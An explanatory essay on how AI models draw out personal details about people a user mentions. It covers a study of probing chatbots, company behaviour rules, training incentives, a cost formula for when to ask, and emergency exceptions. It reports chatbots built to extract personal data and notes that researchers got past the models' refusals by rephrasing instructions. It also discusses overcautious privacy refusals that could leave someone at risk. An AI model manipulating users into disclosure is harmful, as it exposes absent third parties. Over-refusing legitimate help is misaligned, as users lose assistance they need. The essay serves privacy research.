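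More than 90% of the people who talked to an information-seeking chatbot disclosed some personal data, and more than 80% responded to every request for it. On a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for the same kind of information, only 24% of people disclosed anything, and 6% filled in everything. People most often told the chatbots mild details such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned their health or income.

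The direct and user-benefit chatbots got more answers, but people who talked to them were more likely to say they had given false or incomplete information. The researchers compared some conversations with details that participants had registered on the recruitment site, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. In the Scharff experiments, direct questions similarly made people feel they had revealed more than they had.

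The study measured only what people reveal about themselves. Ben's manager has less to lose by answering questions about Ben, so the results may understate how readily people answer questions about others. The three models were also small by current standards, and the largest seemed to draw out more information than the others without making participants much more suspicious.

All the models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask users for personal information. The researchers got around this by presenting the task differently in the instructions, which required little technical skill. The models' existing tendency to refuse was therefore too weak to stop an operator who wanted them to probe.

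Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, but they share some of the reciprocal style's warmth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for them to be supportive and empathetic when users discuss mental health. The experiment can't show whether sympathy alone makes people reveal more, because every reciprocal chatbot also asked for personal information.

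Assistants can also prolong a conversation without asking anything personal. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies, such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI didn't say how often ChatGPT had used such phrases or whether they led users to say more. But each extra turn gives the manager another chance to mention Ben. Companion apps could have a stronger effect because people use them to talk about their lives. OpenAI tells its models not to initiate greater emotional closeness, even with users who treat them as companions.

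### Looking up, storing and asking

An assistant can protect someone a user mentions by declining to do any of three things, and a company may have a rule about only one of them.

| Practice | What the assistant declines to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to look someone up | Find or reveal private facts that the user doesn't have | A stranger asks for Ben's home address |
| Declining to store | Save a detail that the user has supplied | The manager mentions Ben's kidneys, and the assistant saves no note of it |
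| Refusal to probe | Ask for a detail that the task doesn't need | The assistant writes the rota without asking where Ben goes |

OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests to look up private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and neither users nor developers can override this. In one of its examples, somebody asks for the home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details of everyone who works at a company. The assistant should refuse but suggest another way to approach the company about a partnership.

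Assistants appear to follow such rules at least sometimes. *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, published by the American privacy group EPIC, reports asking Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, at least at first. This was an easy test, because the question didn't include a name or a reason for wanting the address.

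OpenAI treats information that the user supplies very differently. If a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of their names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should make it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. That is sensible for a single reply, but it leaves out what builds up in the user's record. Separate storage rules have to cover that, such as Claude's default of not saving health topics.

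OpenAI's advice on asking questions comes closer to refusal to probe. OpenAI says its models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and should first try to fill gaps from the context or other trusted sources. It warns that trivial questions "may waste the user's time and cognitive resources" and suggests stating an assumption that the user can correct. An assistant that followed this advice might assume that Ben works every afternoon, write the rota accordingly, and tell the user about the assumption.

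This advice would prevent some questions about Ben, but only because they would annoy his manager. If she enjoyed talking about him, the stated reason for not asking would no longer apply. The advice is also a guideline, the weakest of OpenAI's five levels of authority, so a developer's instructions can override it. A rule meant to protect Ben from an operator who wanted information about him would need the same high level of authority as the rule on looking people up.

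OpenAI already warns its models that even a reputable outside tool can be risky if it "requests information that is unnecessary for the user's task". The same standard could apply to what ChatGPT asks the manager. OpenAI also wants its models to consider the preferences of people outside the conversation when they interpret instructions, which could support such a rule. But OpenAI does not say, in either its privacy rule or its advice on questions, that the assistant should avoid asking for unnecessary details about people the user mentions for those people's sake.

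These are the rules from October 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged then that its models didn't yet fully follow them. According to its release notes, it updated the rules in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly the parts on teenagers, false premises, and being clear about what the assistant can do. OpenAI announced no privacy changes, but both updates included small edits that it didn't list.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules the company might have written. Such a model might not ask where Ben goes, because it doesn't need the answer, even if nobody had written a rule about it. The drawback is that outsiders have no written rule to check Claude against, so they would have to observe what it asks in many conversations about other people.

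### Why training can encourage questions

Developers have good reason to want assistants that ask questions. An assistant that guesses what a vague request means may do the wrong task, and the mistake can be serious if it is booking travel or sending messages. *CLAIM* (2026), one of many attempts to improve this skill, uses measurements of a model's uncertainty to guide its clarifying questions. It cites one paper arguing that models should ask questions before they write code, and another on teaching models to ask by considering how the conversation would continue.

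Good advice about people often needs details about them. If a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to decide for her. It recommends that the assistant suggest she think back to when her feelings changed and ask her "what felt different". This is a reasonable way to help her think, but it also invites her to describe her boyfriend's behaviour, and her answer would go into the chat log.

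If a developer trains a model to give answers that users rate highly, the people those users discuss have no say in the ratings. An extra fact about Ben will sometimes improve the answer his manager gets and rarely make it worse, and the only drawback the manager notices is the time it takes to reply. This training would therefore encourage the model to ask about Ben until the questions began to irritate his manager.

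OpenAI's weighing of costs can be written as a formula. The assistant should ask when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of that mistake to the user, and c is the cost to the user of answering. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ben can't work the afternoon shift, and a mistake would take the manager 20 minutes to fix. Asking saves her six minutes on average, and answering takes a few seconds, so the assistant should ask. Refusal to probe adds the expected harm to the mentioned person, h:

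p × L > c + h

Nobody can estimate h well, because it depends on what else is in the record and who may read it. But if every likely answer would lead to the same rota, the manager loses nothing by guessing wrong. L is then zero, and the question isn't worth asking, however small the harm to Ben. The assistant can reject many questions this way without knowing anything about dialysis.

A developer could train a model to ask for less by checking whether each answer it requested from the user changed the result. After a conversation, software would remove that answer, have the model redo the task and compare the two results. If they matched, the model would lose some of its reward for having asked. Models often word the same result differently, so the software would have to look for substantive changes, such as a different person on the Tuesday shift.

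Simply instructing an assistant to ask for less might also help, but developers would need to test it. In MemJoin, an instruction to protect privacy roughly halved disclosures with one memory system and made no clear difference with another.

### Testing a question before asking it

Before asking a question, an assistant could run a similar check by drafting the result for each likely answer and seeing whether the drafts differ in a way the user would care about. If they do, it would ask the least revealing question whose answer could determine which draft to use.

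*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) applies a related idea to what users type. Its algorithm looks for the version of a prompt that reveals the least while still getting a useful answer. The researchers found that the most powerful models could manage with less information than smaller ones. If the same is true of the questions assistants ask, better models should need to ask less about Ben, but they would probably also be better at guessing what his manager had left out.

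A second model could also check each question before the user sees it. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an interview chatbot with a similar step, in which a separate prompt rewrites the chatbot's next message as one targeted question strictly on the current topic. Another prompt looks for personal details in what the user types, including health and financial information. It covers details about any real person who isn't in a public context, so it could flag a remark about Ben's kidneys. It would probably miss the timetable of his mornings, because that doesn't look like health information. The researcher chooses the topic of a research interview, but an assistant would have to work out what a request for a rota covers.

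Suppose the manager asks in June for a plan for the three-day staff outing, and the assistant has three possible questions about Ben.

| Possible question | Likely answers | Effect on the plan | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will Ben come for part of the trip?" | Yes, or no | Changes the rooms and transport | Ask |
| "How long has Ben worked for you?" | A year, or ten years | None | Not ask |
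| "Why can't Ben stay for all three days?" | Childcare, treatment, or a dislike of hotels | Might change the location or the dates | Suggest that she ask Ben what would make it easier for him |

The question about Ben's years at the garden centre fails even though it sounds harmless and would pass a filter for sensitive subjects.

The question about Ben's reasons is the hard case. It passes a literal version of the test, because an answer about childcare might lead the assistant to suggest a hotel that takes children. But the plan depends on what Ben needs, not why he needs it. If his manager asks him what would help, he might say he would like to be back by Thursday night, and he can keep the reason to himself, a choice the rest of the process doesn't give him.

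The check itself creates a privacy risk. To draft a plan for each likely answer, the model might have to consider the possibility that Ben is having hospital treatment. Google, for example, collects its models' thinking steps, so a guess about his health could end up in the record. The assistant should therefore compare practical requirements, such as an early return, instead of possible reasons for them. The provider should also delete the unused drafts.

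A question can also improve the answer when the assistant shouldn't be helping at all. If a man wants to find a wife who has left him, asking him where her friends live would improve the answer. The assistant has to decide whether to help before it considers which details it needs. OpenAI's privacy rule would apply, since he wants private information about where someone is.

### When the mentioned person is dangerous

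Teaching a model not to probe could do serious harm if the model became generally reluctant to discuss other people. Suppose a woman writes that her brother has stopped taking his medication, has threatened their mother and is living in her house. An assistant that avoids details about relatives might say it can't discuss another person's health, or offer only general advice about family conflict, which would protect some of the brother's privacy but might result in their mother getting hurt.

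The test gives the right result here if the assistant applies it properly. The advice would change depending on whether he is in the house now, whether he has a weapon and whether their mother can leave safely. The name of his illness might matter to a doctor later, but it wouldn't change whether their mother should get out tonight. His job history and past relationships would matter even less at that point.

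Assistants should also give urgent advice before asking questions, because in an emergency each question delays help. OpenAI tells its models to try to prevent imminent harm when they recognise a dangerous situation. In one of its examples, a user is frightened because somebody is hanging around outside late at night and won't leave. The recommended reply starts with advice to call the emergency services and doesn't ask for a description of the person first. The woman with the violent brother should likewise get urgent advice first.

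OpenAI seems aware that models can become too cautious about privacy. The company considers it a mistake to refuse to give out a mayor's office phone number, list estate agents who advertise their services or reformat the student directory. Developers who trained a model to ask for less would need similar examples of necessary questions. A question such as "When is he usually out of the house?" would be intrusive in an example about Ben's rota but essential in one about a woman planning to leave her partner safely.

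The formula shows why a dangerous relative should get less protection from questions. When a wrong guess might lead to someone's death, L is so large that even a small chance of being wrong can justify asking. But this justifies only questions that could affect the mother's safety, not collecting everything the woman knows about her brother.

### What users say without a question

Refusal to probe would have prevented none of the three remarks about Ben, because his manager volunteered them all.

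It could still limit what she adds. In the invented calculation, her answer that Ben is usually worn out when he gets to work would raise the chance that he is on dialysis from 75% to about 97%. If the record held only the remark about his mornings, the same answer would raise the chance from 2% to about 17%.

The effect of refusing to probe depends on how many details about other people users give in answer to the assistant's questions. In a hypothetical case where a quarter of the details came from questions, and half of those answered unnecessary questions, refusing to probe would keep out one detail in eight. Researchers could measure the real numbers in donated chat histories by checking whether the assistant's previous message had asked for each detail about a mentioned person.

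In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the benign chatbots seldom asked for personal data and learned almost nothing about most participants. But the participants were in a paid study that took about 20 minutes, so the result is weak evidence that people say little unless asked. People with real problems to solve tell assistants far more. Zaman and Garimella detected personal information in about a third of the messages in complete ChatGPT histories, and Zhan and colleagues note earlier research that found medical records and payslips in conversations with ChatGPT.

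An assistant can at least avoid encouraging further disclosure. If the manager mentions, while asking for a rota, that Ben looked terrible again and she is worried, ignoring the remark might seem cold, but "What do you think is wrong with him?" would invite her to speculate about his health. OpenAI's example of a user who complains that a colleague types slowly is a useful model. The assistant says that this sounds frustrating, "especially if it slows things down for you", which responds to the user's feelings without asking for more about the colleague. Ben's manager could get a similar sympathetic sentence and then her rota, though the chat log would still contain what she said about him.
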